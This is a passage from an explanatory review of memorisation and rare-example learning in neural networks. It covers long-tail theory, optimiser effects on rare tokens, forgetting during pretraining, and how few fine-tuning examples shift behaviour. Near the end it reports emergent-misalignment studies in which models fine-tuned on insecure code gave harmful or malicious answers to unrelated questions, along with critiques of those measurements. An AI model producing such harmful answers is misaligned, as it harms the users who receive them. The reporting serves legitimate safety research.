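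About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of randomly chosen images. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it isn't large.

A more specific prediction is that many test images should each depend on one particular training image. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images with the same label. The training image had to have a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and its presence in the training set had to raise the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

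| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 33 (0.33%) | 888 (8.88%) | 1,462 (2.92%) |
| Of these, test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

They then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000, and retrained. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall decline. This is the best evidence for the theory, because the damage was concentrated on the images where the theory predicts it. However, some of the pairs are artefacts. When the effect of the training image exceeded 40 points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the pairs had smaller effects, and most of those showed similar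 objects in different photographs.

Feldman and Zhang also trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal representation of each image, and retrained only the final layer on the random selections. Just 38 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorisation evidently happens in the representation rather than the final layer.

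Another experiment on ImageNet seems to show the opposite. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) reports that removing the images with the least influence on their own predictions hurt accuracy more than removing those with the most. However, the study ranked images using an approximation that avoids retraining, and Usynin and colleagues note that such approximations often agree poorly with the effect of actually removing an example. It also compared the two extremes with each other, not with a random selection. A model can lose more accuracy without its unusual examples than without a random selection, and still lose a lot of accuracy without a large block of typical ones.

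*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) disputes what the score measures. It argues that the score directly measures generalisation, because it depends on whether the rest of the data would have led to the right label. The study instead measured memorisation by how accurately a network predicts labels assigned to images at random, and found no correlation between this accuracy and the score on CIFAR-100. It concludes that reducing memorisation and improving generalisation are not directly coupled. This doesn't refute Feldman's theorem, which uses his own definition of memorisation, but a result about one kind of memorisation may not hold for the other.

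### When irrelevant details must be memorised

Under Feldman's theorem, a model needs to remember only the labels of rare examples. Language models sometimes memorise much more, including phone numbers and addresses that seem useless for predicting anything else. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) showed in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that some tasks cannot be learned accurately without memorising such seemingly useless details.

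In one task, each example is a list of d yes/no features, and the model must name the example's group. Each group has a few fixed features, and the rest vary at random. Given many examples from a group, an algorithm can find the features that never change and discard the others. A single example doesn't reveal which features are fixed, so the model has to retain nearly all d features or lose accuracy.

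Another task is a simplified form of next-token prediction. Each group has its own random string of d bits. A training example names the group and gives the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point, with some bits possibly wrong. The model must predict the next bit of a new example. If the training set contains only one example from the group, the model could be tested on any position in that example, so it needs to remember all of it, including any wrong bits.

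Brown and colleagues state the general result in terms of information:

I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd)

Here X is the training data, M is the trained model, and P is the true distribution the data came from. The left side is the number of bits about X that somebody who already knows P can learn from M. These bits are specific to the training set and irrelevant to the task. The right side means that their number grows at least in proportion to n × d, the size of the whole training set in bits. This bound holds for every algorithm whose error is close enough to the lowest possible.

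For the string task without errors and with a single group, they give a more exact bound. The model must contain at least

(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε)) bits

where ε is the model's error in excess of the best possible, and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The first factor is the average length of a training example. With strings of 1,000 bits and an excess error of 1%, the bound comes to about 430 of an average 500 bits.

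A near-optimal model may have to memorise some examples that are entirely useless. Brown and colleagues describe data in which half of all inputs come from about n moderately rare groups, where n is the number of training examples, and the other half come from an enormous number of groups that will practically never recur. By a rough calculation, about 80% of the training examples are then the only ones from their group. More than half of these are useless, but the data doesn't show which.

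They also trained simple classifiers on artificial data from the feature-list task. An attacker who could only query the trained classifiers recovered, on average, more than 97% of the bits in the singletons.

These tasks require memorisation because data is scarce. If N groups are equally common, a training set of N examples contains exactly one example from about 37% of the groups, but once the set is several times larger than N × log N, almost no group has only one. More data helps less in natural language, because a larger corpus also brings in new rare words and facts.

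### How well the theory fits language

Feldman assumes that subpopulations don't overlap, which rules out ambiguous inputs, though a small amount of overlap makes little difference. Brown and colleagues assume that groups are independent, so learning about one doesn't help with another. They call this a significant simplification for language and expect a weaker result to hold without it. They think the essential conditions are that examples mix useful and irrelevant information and that the algorithm can't tell which is which.

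Texts share much of their structure, so a language model can predict most of a sentence about an unknown village bridge from its knowledge of grammar, villages and bridges. It needs to memorise, in Feldman's sense, only the rest, perhaps the builder's name and a date. A passage that occurs only once word for word may also not be a true singleton, because other documents may overlap with it. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes evidence that models piece together memories from such partly similar passages.

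Memorised exceptions also seem to depend on the computations a model uses for general patterns. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined models that had memorised wrong answers to reasoning problems. Erasing an intermediate result that a model needed to work out correct answers also made it substantially worse at recalling the memorised wrong ones, though its performance on new problems fell further. This doesn't fit the idea that a model stores each group separately, like entries in a table. Shared structure reduces how much a model has to memorise, but it may also make a single planted example easier to learn, because the model can relate it to what it has already learned.

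The theorem concerns the lowest achievable error, and language models' error on rare facts is well above that. The best of the small Wikipedia models described earlier needed about 110 occurrences of a fact to have an even chance of answering correctly. Such a model fails to fit most singletons, and the theorem describes the accuracy it loses as a result. Memorisation is also not always worthwhile. In *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, Cheng and Barber (2026) found that in linear models a nearly perfect fit to the training data can be either necessary for the best predictions or harmful, depending on the prior distribution and the amount of noise.

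The definition extends fairly easily to language models. Usynin and colleagues replace the chance of a correct label with any measure of performance, which for a language model could be the probability it assigns to a passage. The theory is harder to test on text, and the most direct test still used classification. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, fine-tuned a small pretrained model on three tasks: judging the tone of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. In all three, removing the most memorised training examples reduced accuracy much more than removing random ones.

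The memorised film reviews were unusual in the way the theory predicts. In the most memorised tenth of negative reviews, 35.8% of phrases were positive, compared with 23.2% in all negative reviews and 14.9% in the least memorised tenth. A negative review that praises the acting is hard to classify using what a model learns from other reviews. But the training sets had only 7,000 to 10,000 examples, and Zheng and Jiang estimated memorisation with the kind of approximation that Usynin and colleagues criticise.

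The effect may not depend on labels. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) repeated the removal test on image models that learn without labels, as language models do in pretraining. Removing memorised images again hurt performance more than removing random ones, including on later tasks such as estimating depth.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) drops the assumption of separate groups. In its setup, each example combines several features, some common and some rare, and the correct output is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise with variance σ². The paper proves that a linear model which fits its training data as closely as possible can learn certain features from one appearance. If a new input combines t of these features, the expected squared error is at most about σ²t,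 even if the features never appeared together in training. Learning a feature from a single example can therefore help more than the feature's frequency suggests, because the model can reuse it in many combinations.

A similar effect occurred in neural networks trained to add three handwritten digits. The training data also included unfamiliar characters that each appeared only once. Networks that processed each image separately and memorised the training data could handle new combinations containing two of these characters. Networks did much worse if strong regularisation kept them from memorising, or if they processed the three images as a single input.

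Similarly, a language model can learn facts by rote and become able to use them later in training. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) first made models memorise associations linked by a meaningless token, then fine-tuned them to give the token a meaning. The models could generalise from a single memorised association and a single prompt.

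## What happens in training when a model meets a rare example?

A model usually predicts a rare example badly, so training updates the weights to improve the prediction. This update can have a larger effect than the example's small share of the data suggests, because much of the other text hardly affects the weights involved, and Adam, the usual training algorithm, enlarges updates to weights that seldom receive any. Most of the improvement fades over the next tens of thousands of steps unless the pattern appears again.

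### From a surprising token to a change in the weights

Suppose a web page states that the builder of a village bridge was Tobias Quill, and the model gives the surname a probability of 0.1%. To get that probability, the network first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score has a simple form:

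gradient for a token's score = predicted probability − target

The target is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. The gradient for "Quill" is therefore 0.001 − 1 = −0.999. Training moves against the gradient, so the score for "Quill" rises. Every other token has a gradient equal to its own probability, so the scores of the most likely wrong names fall the most.

If the model had given the right token a probability of 90%, the gradient would have been only −0.1, which is why predictable text changes the weights so little. But the gradient can't go beyond −1. It is hardly larger in magnitude at a probability of one in a million than at one in a thousand, although the loss is twice as high. The model therefore needs more exposures to learn extremely unlikely tokens.

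In the last layer, each token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the preceding text. The gradient for one of these weights is the error (predicted probability minus target) times the number that the weight multiplies. If that number is zero for some text, the text doesn't change the weight.

### An illustration with one weight

The following model is an illustration, much simpler than any real network. It has a single feature x, which is 1 if the text mentions the bridge and 0 if it doesn't, and a single adjustable weight w. The probability of some behaviour, such as naming Quill, is

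p = σ(wx − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Without the feature, the log-odds of the behaviour, log(p / (1 − p)), are −b. With b = 10, the behaviour has a probability of about one in 22,000. Training starts at w = 0, and the behaviour is the right answer in every example that has the feature.

In such an example the gradient for w is p − 1. With step size η, one exposure therefore raises w by

η(1 − p) = η / (1 + e^(w−b))

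If each step is small, n can be treated as a continuous quantity, which gives (1 + e^(w−b)) dw = η dn. Integrating from w = 0 yields

w + e^(w−b) − e^(−b) = ηn

The behaviour has an even chance when w = b, so the number of exposures needed is

n = (b + 1 − e^(−b)) / η

For b = 10 and η = 0.05, this comes to about 220.

| Exposures | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 220 | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
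| Probability of the behaviour | 0.005% | 0.06% | 0.7% | 7% | 36% | 50% | 79% | 93% |

Examples without the feature have x = 0, so they contribute no gradient to w. The answer is 220 whether the rest of the corpus contains a million examples or a billion.

The first 100 exposures multiply the probability by almost 150 but leave it below 1%, so a tester who looked only at the model's answers would conclude that it had learned nothing. If the behaviour were ten times less likely at the outset, the model would need only about 46 more exposures. The choice of η matters much more, since doubling it halves the number of exposures needed from 220 to 110. The figure of 220 therefore isn't a prediction about any real model.

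### What the illustration leaves out

Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including steps whose batch doesn't contain the feature. In the illustration, an exposure at w = 10 adds only 0.025. If w loses more than 0.25% of its value between exposures, it can never grow large enough to give an even chance. With weight decay, the spacing of the exposures therefore matters as well as their number.

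Real examples also share features. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) point out in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that if the representations of all examples were orthogonal (roughly, had nothing in common), a model would learn each one independently. The single weight above is isolated in this way. In transformers, the representations of different tokens overlap, more so in deeper layers, so ordinary text alters the weights that a rare example relies on.

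Sharing can also help. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the final 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, chosen by coin flip. They compared the result with the official model, which had trained on the same data without the insertions. Inserting a scientific paper once raised its average log-probability per token by 0.023 more than its partner's. But scientific papers that they never inserted also gained 0.042, nearly twice that extra gain, presumably from the related papers that they did insert.

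The illustration is roughly right in one respect, which is that each early exposure raises the log-odds by nearly the same amount. Banaei and colleagues found that, for papers inserted up to 32 times, the gain in log-probability was close to proportional to the number of exposures.

### Why Adam helps with rare tokens

In a real batch, a rare passage may supply only about a thousandth of the average gradient, so with plain gradient descent its η is tiny. Adam largely removes this disadvantage. For each weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient g, and a running average v of the squared gradient:

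m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old gradients fade from the averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The full version also has a correction that matters only early in training. If all of a weight's gradients become a thousand times smaller, m and √v both shrink by that factor, and the step stays the same.

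When a weight receives one gradient g after a long period without any, it moves over the next few dozen steps. By the equations, the total movement is about 32 times the learning rate with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, or about 6 times with β₂ = 0.95. The size of g cancels out as long as √v stays well above ε. Being one passage among a thousand therefore barely reduces the rare example's effect on a weight that no other passage uses.

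To measure how much this helps, Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text, once with Adam and once with SGD, the standard form of gradient descent. They sorted the tokens by frequency and divided them into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the data. Adam reduced the loss on every group. SGD made little or no progress on the rare groups, and after 15,000 steps its loss on the rarest group was still higher than at the start. The same pattern appeared on held-out text.

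Rare tokens might simply be harder to predict, so Kunstner and colleagues also created rare classes artificially. They started with about 5,000 images of each of the ten handwritten digits and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each, marked by a small barcode. The new classes made up half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on them, while Adam learned both halves. When the barcoded images were the only training data, both methods reached negligible error within 200 steps. The images were evidently easy to learn, and gradient descent failed on them in the mixed data because the other classes were far more common.

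The difficulty comes from using one step size for every class. Suppose one class makes up 10% of the data and another 0.01%. A step size that suits the common class corrects only about 0.1% of the rare class's error per step, so halving that error takes about 700 steps. A much larger step size would make training unstable on the common class.

The gap remained when every step used the full data set, so random sampling doesn't explain it. Sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient, did about as well as Adam. For a simple case with no overlap between classes, Kunstner and colleagues proved that under gradient descent the loss on a class falls as 1 / (frequency × time). Frequency times time is proportional to the number of exposures, so this agrees with the one-weight model, where the loss eventually approaches 1/(ηn). Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially, at a rate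 that doesn't depend on frequency.

These experiments concern rare tokens and rare classes, but a rare fact may consist entirely of common tokens. Kunstner and colleagues only suggest that Adam may also help with such facts, if particular weights in the middle of the network correspond to rare phrases or rules.

### When Adam underestimates rare tokens

Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a rare token's probability settles below its true frequency. In most batches the token is never the right answer, so its score receives a small downward push. When the token does appear, its score receives a large upward push, but the large gradient also raises v, so Adam divides that push by a large number. During the long gap that follows, v shrinks, and Adam divides the small downward pushes by smaller and smaller numbers.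 As a result, the downward pushes have too much influence on the token's score.

The size of the bias depends on

κ = (1 − β₂) / (qB)

where q is the token's frequency and B is the number of tokens in a batch. This is the average gap between appearances relative to the time v takes to forget. For RMSProp, which is Adam without the averaging of g, and a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar derived the limit

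final probability / true frequency = κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

The ratio is 77% for κ = 1, 22% for κ = 5 and 3% for κ = 10. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks the upward and downward pushes equally.

The formula overestimates the probability that a model learns for tokens that appear at random times. In one simulation with κ near 5, the probability settled at about 3% of the true frequency, not the predicted 22%. Kar also trained a small language model on artificial text. With β₂ = 0.95, tokens expected less than once in 20 batches typically received about 7% of the probability they should have had. With β₂ = 0.999, they received about 94%. With SGD, they received 80%, and Kar attributes the shortfall to incomplete training. SGD's predictions were still the closest overall to the distribution that generated the text.

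The two papers are compatible because Kunstner and colleagues measured how fast a model starts to learn rare tokens, while Kar calculated the probabilities it eventually assigns them. Their batch sizes also differ greatly. In the GPT-2 experiment, a batch contained about 524,000 tokens. With the common setting of β₂ = 0.999, a token that occurs once in 100 million tokens would have a κ of about 0.2, and Kar's formula predicts that the model's probability for it would be only about 5% too low.

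With β₂ = 0.95 and a pretraining batch of 4 million tokens, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than about one in 80 million. With a fine-tuning batch of 4,096 tokens, the threshold is about one in 82,000, and a substantial part of the vocabulary can be rarer than that. Adam's advantage should therefore outweigh the bias in pretraining, but the bias could matter in fine-tuning with small batches. Nobody has measured the bias in a large language model.

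A newer algorithm, Muon, normalises the update to a whole matrix of weights instead of treating each weight separately. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that models trained with Muon learn rare classes more effectively than those trained with Adam, mainly because of Muon's effect on the feed-forward layers and part of the attention layers. The paper also proves that a one-layer model trained with Muon learns common and rare classes at a similar pace, whereas Adam can leave large differences between them.

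### Neurons with a large effect on rare tokens

Some neurons affect predictions of rare tokens much more than others. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, studied the last feed-forward layer of several models. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average value and recorded how much the loss on rare tokens changed. In Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, 87.4% of the neurons had almost no effect, while 1.7% had a larger effect than the trend among the other influential neurons predicted. This small group emerged gradually during training and includes neurons that make rare tokens more likely and others that make them less likely.

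In a follow-up, *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), the influential group made up about 1% of the neurons in the GPT-2 and Pythia models tested. No such group appeared for common tokens. The group's neurons tended to be active together, but the paper describes them as scattered through the layer.

The evidence that these neurons are scattered is mixed. In *Distributed Specialization*, they had higher clustering scores than random neurons in all five models, but only one of the differences was statistically significant. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, then found scores close to those of random neurons in two models.

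Rare tokens also don't seem to reach these neurons by a special route. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Switching off the most influential head reduced the neurons' activity by about 8%, compared with about 7% for a random head. Switching off all the heads in a layer reduced it by 42–45%.

If the finding holds up, a model learns many rare tokens partly through the same few neurons, unlike in the one-weight model, where each rare feature has its own weight. But the results describe trained models, and Liu says they are correlational and don't show how the specialisation arises. *Distributed Specialization* also excluded the rarest tokens because they behaved inconsistently, so the finding may not apply to a token that occurs only a handful of times.

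### How quickly the gain fades

Chang and colleagues tracked OLMo step by step after inserting passages about invented entities into its training data. The log-probability of the right words rose within a few steps of each insertion, then declined. When they repeated a passage every 100 steps, some of the earlier gain remained, so the gains accumulated.

They measured forgetting as the share of the peak gain that remained. Between steps t₁ and t₂ after the peak, this share falls by roughly

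a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

For the 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on 500 billion tokens, a was 0.25 for sentences from passages repeated word for word. The model therefore lost a quarter of the peak gain between steps 10 and 100, another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000, and so on. With paraphrased passages, a was 0.21. The gain faded more slowly for conclusions that combined several sentences, where a was 0.20 for repeated passages and 0.15 for paraphrased ones.

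Chang and colleagues extrapolate that the gain from repeated passages would disappear after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. They infer that a fact that recurs less often than this may never become probable enough for the model to state it, however long pretraining lasts. If so, the spacing between a rare fact's appearances would matter as well as their total number. They note that the real threshold probably varies between facts. The estimate also extrapolates far beyond their data, which cover only about 1,500 steps after the last insertion.

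Smaller batches made forgetting faster. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 passages to 128, the projected point of complete forgetting moved from 105 billion tokens to about 3 billion. The difference is much smaller in training steps, about 25,000 compared with 11,000, so most of the effect comes from fitting more updates into the same amount of text.

Two later measurements can be used to check the extrapolation. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted test questions four times into the training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, which raised its accuracy on them by an average of 17 percentage points. After 25,000 more steps, 87% of the increase had disappeared. Banaei and colleagues found that documents inserted in the first 4,000 steps kept at most 21% of their measured peak gain at the end of the run.

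| | Gain measured in | Later training | Gain remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Log-probability of the right words | 25,000 steps (extrapolated) | None |
| Bordt and colleagues | Accuracy on test questions | 25,000 steps | 13% |
| Banaei and colleagues | Log-probability of the document | About 20,000 to 24,000 steps | At most 21% |

These results agree fairly well given the different measures. The model loses most of the gain within about 25,000 steps, but probably not all of it. The learning rate in the run by Banaei and colleagues fell steadily to zero, which should have slowed forgetting towards the end.

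Researchers who measure only after training can miss this forgetting. Banaei and colleagues found that the final gain depended only weakly on when a document appeared. The model saw early documents at a higher learning rate but had more time to forget them, and the two differences largely offset each other. After the full official post-training recipe, 89% of the average effect remained.

### More clean data and larger models

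Bordt and colleagues also varied the amount of other training text while keeping the number of exposures fixed. They measured this text in multiples of the "Chinchilla" amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. For a model with 124 million parameters, 12 exposures to a test question raised accuracy by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount but had no detectable effect at 15 times. In a separate run, they concentrated the exposures in one early stretch of training. After the model had trained on five more Chinchilla amounts, about 12 billion tokens, even 144 exposures no longer affected accuracy.

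More clean text therefore weakened the effect of a fixed number of examples, unlike in the one-weight model. But when the model grew along with the data, the same number of examples could have a larger effect, at least for ordinary test questions. Four exposures raised accuracy by about 6 points in the 124-million-parameter model and by about 16 points in one with 1.6 billion parameters, although the larger model had trained on 13 times as much text, so the examples were a smaller share of its data. The trend was not uniform, partly because with many repetitions all the models answered nearly every question correctly.

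Weight decay sets a minimum rate of forgetting, according to Bordt and colleagues. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, it multiplies every weight by 0.99997 at each step, so only about 5% of an early update remains after 100,000 steps. In their experiments, forgetting was faster than weight decay alone would predict. They estimate from the published training settings that OLMo-7B and Llama 3 405B have forgotten the data from the beginning of their training.

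### Interference from later examples

Most of the remaining forgetting presumably comes from interference, in which later examples change weights that an earlier one relied on. The amount of damage depends on the later examples. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model learned one of 24 facts and then ten others in a fixed order. The researchers taught each fact with either one repeated statement or a variety of examples, choosing the method separately for the original fact and for the later ones.

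| | Later facts: repeated statement | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original fact: repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Original fact: varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The figures show how often the model still answered questions about the original fact correctly. How the model was trained on the original fact made no clear difference. Varied training on the later facts preserved about five times as much accuracy as repetition did. The model was fine-tuned on a short sequence of single facts, so the percentages don't carry over to pretraining, where each batch already contains widely varied text.

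Training on a fact can also have a lasting effect even if the model later answers questions about it wrongly. In the same experiment, the model could still assign a statement of the fact a higher probability than before training, even after it had stopped answering questions about it correctly.

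## Why can a few hundred fine-tuning examples change how a model behaves?

A pretrained model can usually already produce the behaviour a developer wants, so fine-tuning only has to change when that behaviour appears, which can take very few examples. Teaching a model something it didn't learn in pretraining is slower and can damage what it already knows. A small fine-tuning set can also change much more than the developer intended.

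### Learning German and learning when to use it

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer in German. If the model can already write in 100 languages, it only has to learn which one to use, a choice that takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of information. A model that had never seen German would have to learn the language itself, and the genders of 10,000 nouns alone could take up to 10,000 × log₂ 3, or about 16,000 bits, although some genders are predictable from word endings.

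In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can learn to answer in German from training data that contains no German. They told a small open model, Gemma-3-4b-it, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 100,000 of these lists, which contained no words. In one run, the copy answered in German 74% of the time when a prompt contained a name that had also appeared in the training prompts. The copy must have known German before the fine-tuning. But 100,000 examples is a lot for a choice that takes only 6.6 bits to specify, so a few examples can call up an existing ability only if they indicate clearly which ability to use.

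In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) compared how quickly a model learns fine-tuning examples containing facts it already knows and facts it doesn't. They collected 170 answers to each question from Google's PaLM 2-S, using ten different prompts, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it did best on new questions, the model had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all.

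The table shows accuracy on test questions for two of the training sets. A question is "reliable" if the original model's most likely answer was correct with every prompt.

| Facts in the fine-tuning data | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 passes | Reliable questions, stopped early | Reliable questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's top answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
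| Unknown to the original model | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Once the model had learned the unknown facts, it got nearly half of the reliable questions wrong. Across all the mixtures, learning unknown examples lowered accuracy about as much as learning known ones raised it. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a small number of known facts late in training reduces the problem.

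### A thousand examples of assistant style

In 2023, developers commonly tuned assistants on large sets of instructions, some with millions of examples. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people.

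Crowd workers rated LIMA's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's on 43% of 300 test prompts. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples. Adding 30 hand-written dialogues greatly improved LIMA's longer conversations. Refusing harmful requests was harder to teach. With 13 relevant training examples, the model responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

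Zhou and colleagues trained a model on a thousand examples for 15 passes and selected a version from between the fifth and the tenth. That version had been trained on each example 5 to 10 times, for a total of 5,000 to 10,000 exposures.

Later work supports the claim about style but not the stronger claim that a few examples are enough for any task. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on different numbers of examples. Improvements in format levelled off after about 100 examples. Accuracy on mathematics, coding and multi-step questions kept rising, roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task.

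They also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on either the 1,000 LIMA examples or 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA version answered 14.7% of new problems correctly, and the mathematics version answered 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA version's answers on 84.4% of the problems. Preference tests, the main evidence for LIMA, can evidently favor a helpful style even when the answer is wrong.

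Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, defend a more precise version of the hypothesis. They measure how much information it takes to adapt a model with weights θ to a task T:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. If the hypothesis is right, pretraining makes the shortest working program short for many tasks that would otherwise need a long one. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but the length of any working program is an upper limit.

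With random weights, the best program found for Olmo3-7B, an open model, solved 1.1% of school mathematics problems. With pretrained weights, the best program solved 67.6% and was about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) long, far smaller than the terabytes of text used in pretraining. On this view, the steady gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found don't refute the hypothesis, because higher scores can require more information. But the shortest programs were mostly prompts, so their lengths don't measure how little information training needs to change the weights.

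Developers can adapt one general model to many specialist tasks without repeating pretraining, as the 1,000 mathematics problems illustrate. This should also work for a rare language if the pretraining data included enough of it. Badhe and colleagues describe persistent failures in Amharic and Sepedi. A few hundred examples might teach a model to reply in the right language, but they could hardly supply all the vocabulary it lacks.

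### How many dimensions fine-tuning needs

Fine-tuning can change hundreds of millions of weights, but it doesn't need that much freedom. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, restricted the change to

new weights = pretrained weights + P(z)

Here z is a list of d adjustable numbers, and P is a fixed random projection that spreads them over all the weights. The researchers looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. RoBERTa-Large needed 207 or 322 numbers to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases, depending on whether the method also adjusted the scale of each layer. It needed 774 numbers to recognise duplicate questions.

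The number of randomly chosen directions required fell as pretraining went on, and it tended to be lower in larger models. This suggests that after pretraining, many tasks need only a small adjustment to the weights. If good solutions were rare, a few hundred random directions would be unlikely to lead to one.

The paraphrase task had about 3,700 training examples and the duplicate-question task about 363,000, so the result doesn't mean that 200 examples are enough. P also alters all the weights, not just 200 of them. The 90% threshold is fairly lenient. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy on a two-way choice, the target is 76.5%, which requires only about three quarters of the improvement over guessing. The tasks all involved classifying sentences, which is much simpler than writing as an assistant.

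### Narrow examples with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete American bird names from an 1838 book. Clarke and colleagues report that the model adopted a broad 19th-century persona. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models. When Clarke and colleagues replicated the experiment, two small open models trained on 600 such examples showed the persona in at most 10% of responses, though adding modern bird names raised that figure sharply. Betley's group also taught a model a different persona with 90 examples.

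A plausible explanation is that predicting text well requires a model to estimate who is writing, and when. An outdated bird name is more likely in an old book. If the model already represents "19th-century text", strengthening that representation makes all 208 names more likely at once, whereas learning them separately would require many different changes. The same representation also affects what the model writes about medicine or politics.

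Researchers call a harmful version of this effect emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful or malicious answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect. A similar change did not occur when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code itself.

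The rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the 20% comes from eight questions chosen afterwards, and that the rate on 48 questions registered in advance was 6%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds that the results vary with the judge and the cut-off for a bad answer, and that the usual tests can count a loss of ability as misalignment.

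The effect doesn't appear in every model either. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. It usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. In 5 of the 7 affected runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the progress on the task. Betley and colleagues were less optimistic about early stopping. They followed a 32-billion-parameter model through training and found that its performance on the coding task kept improving as misalignment grew.

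Reversing the change may take fewer examples than causing it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used 200 benign examples to eliminate the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the fast recovery in its own experiments was largely an artefact of differences in response length between the data sets.

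### How one new text leaks into other answers

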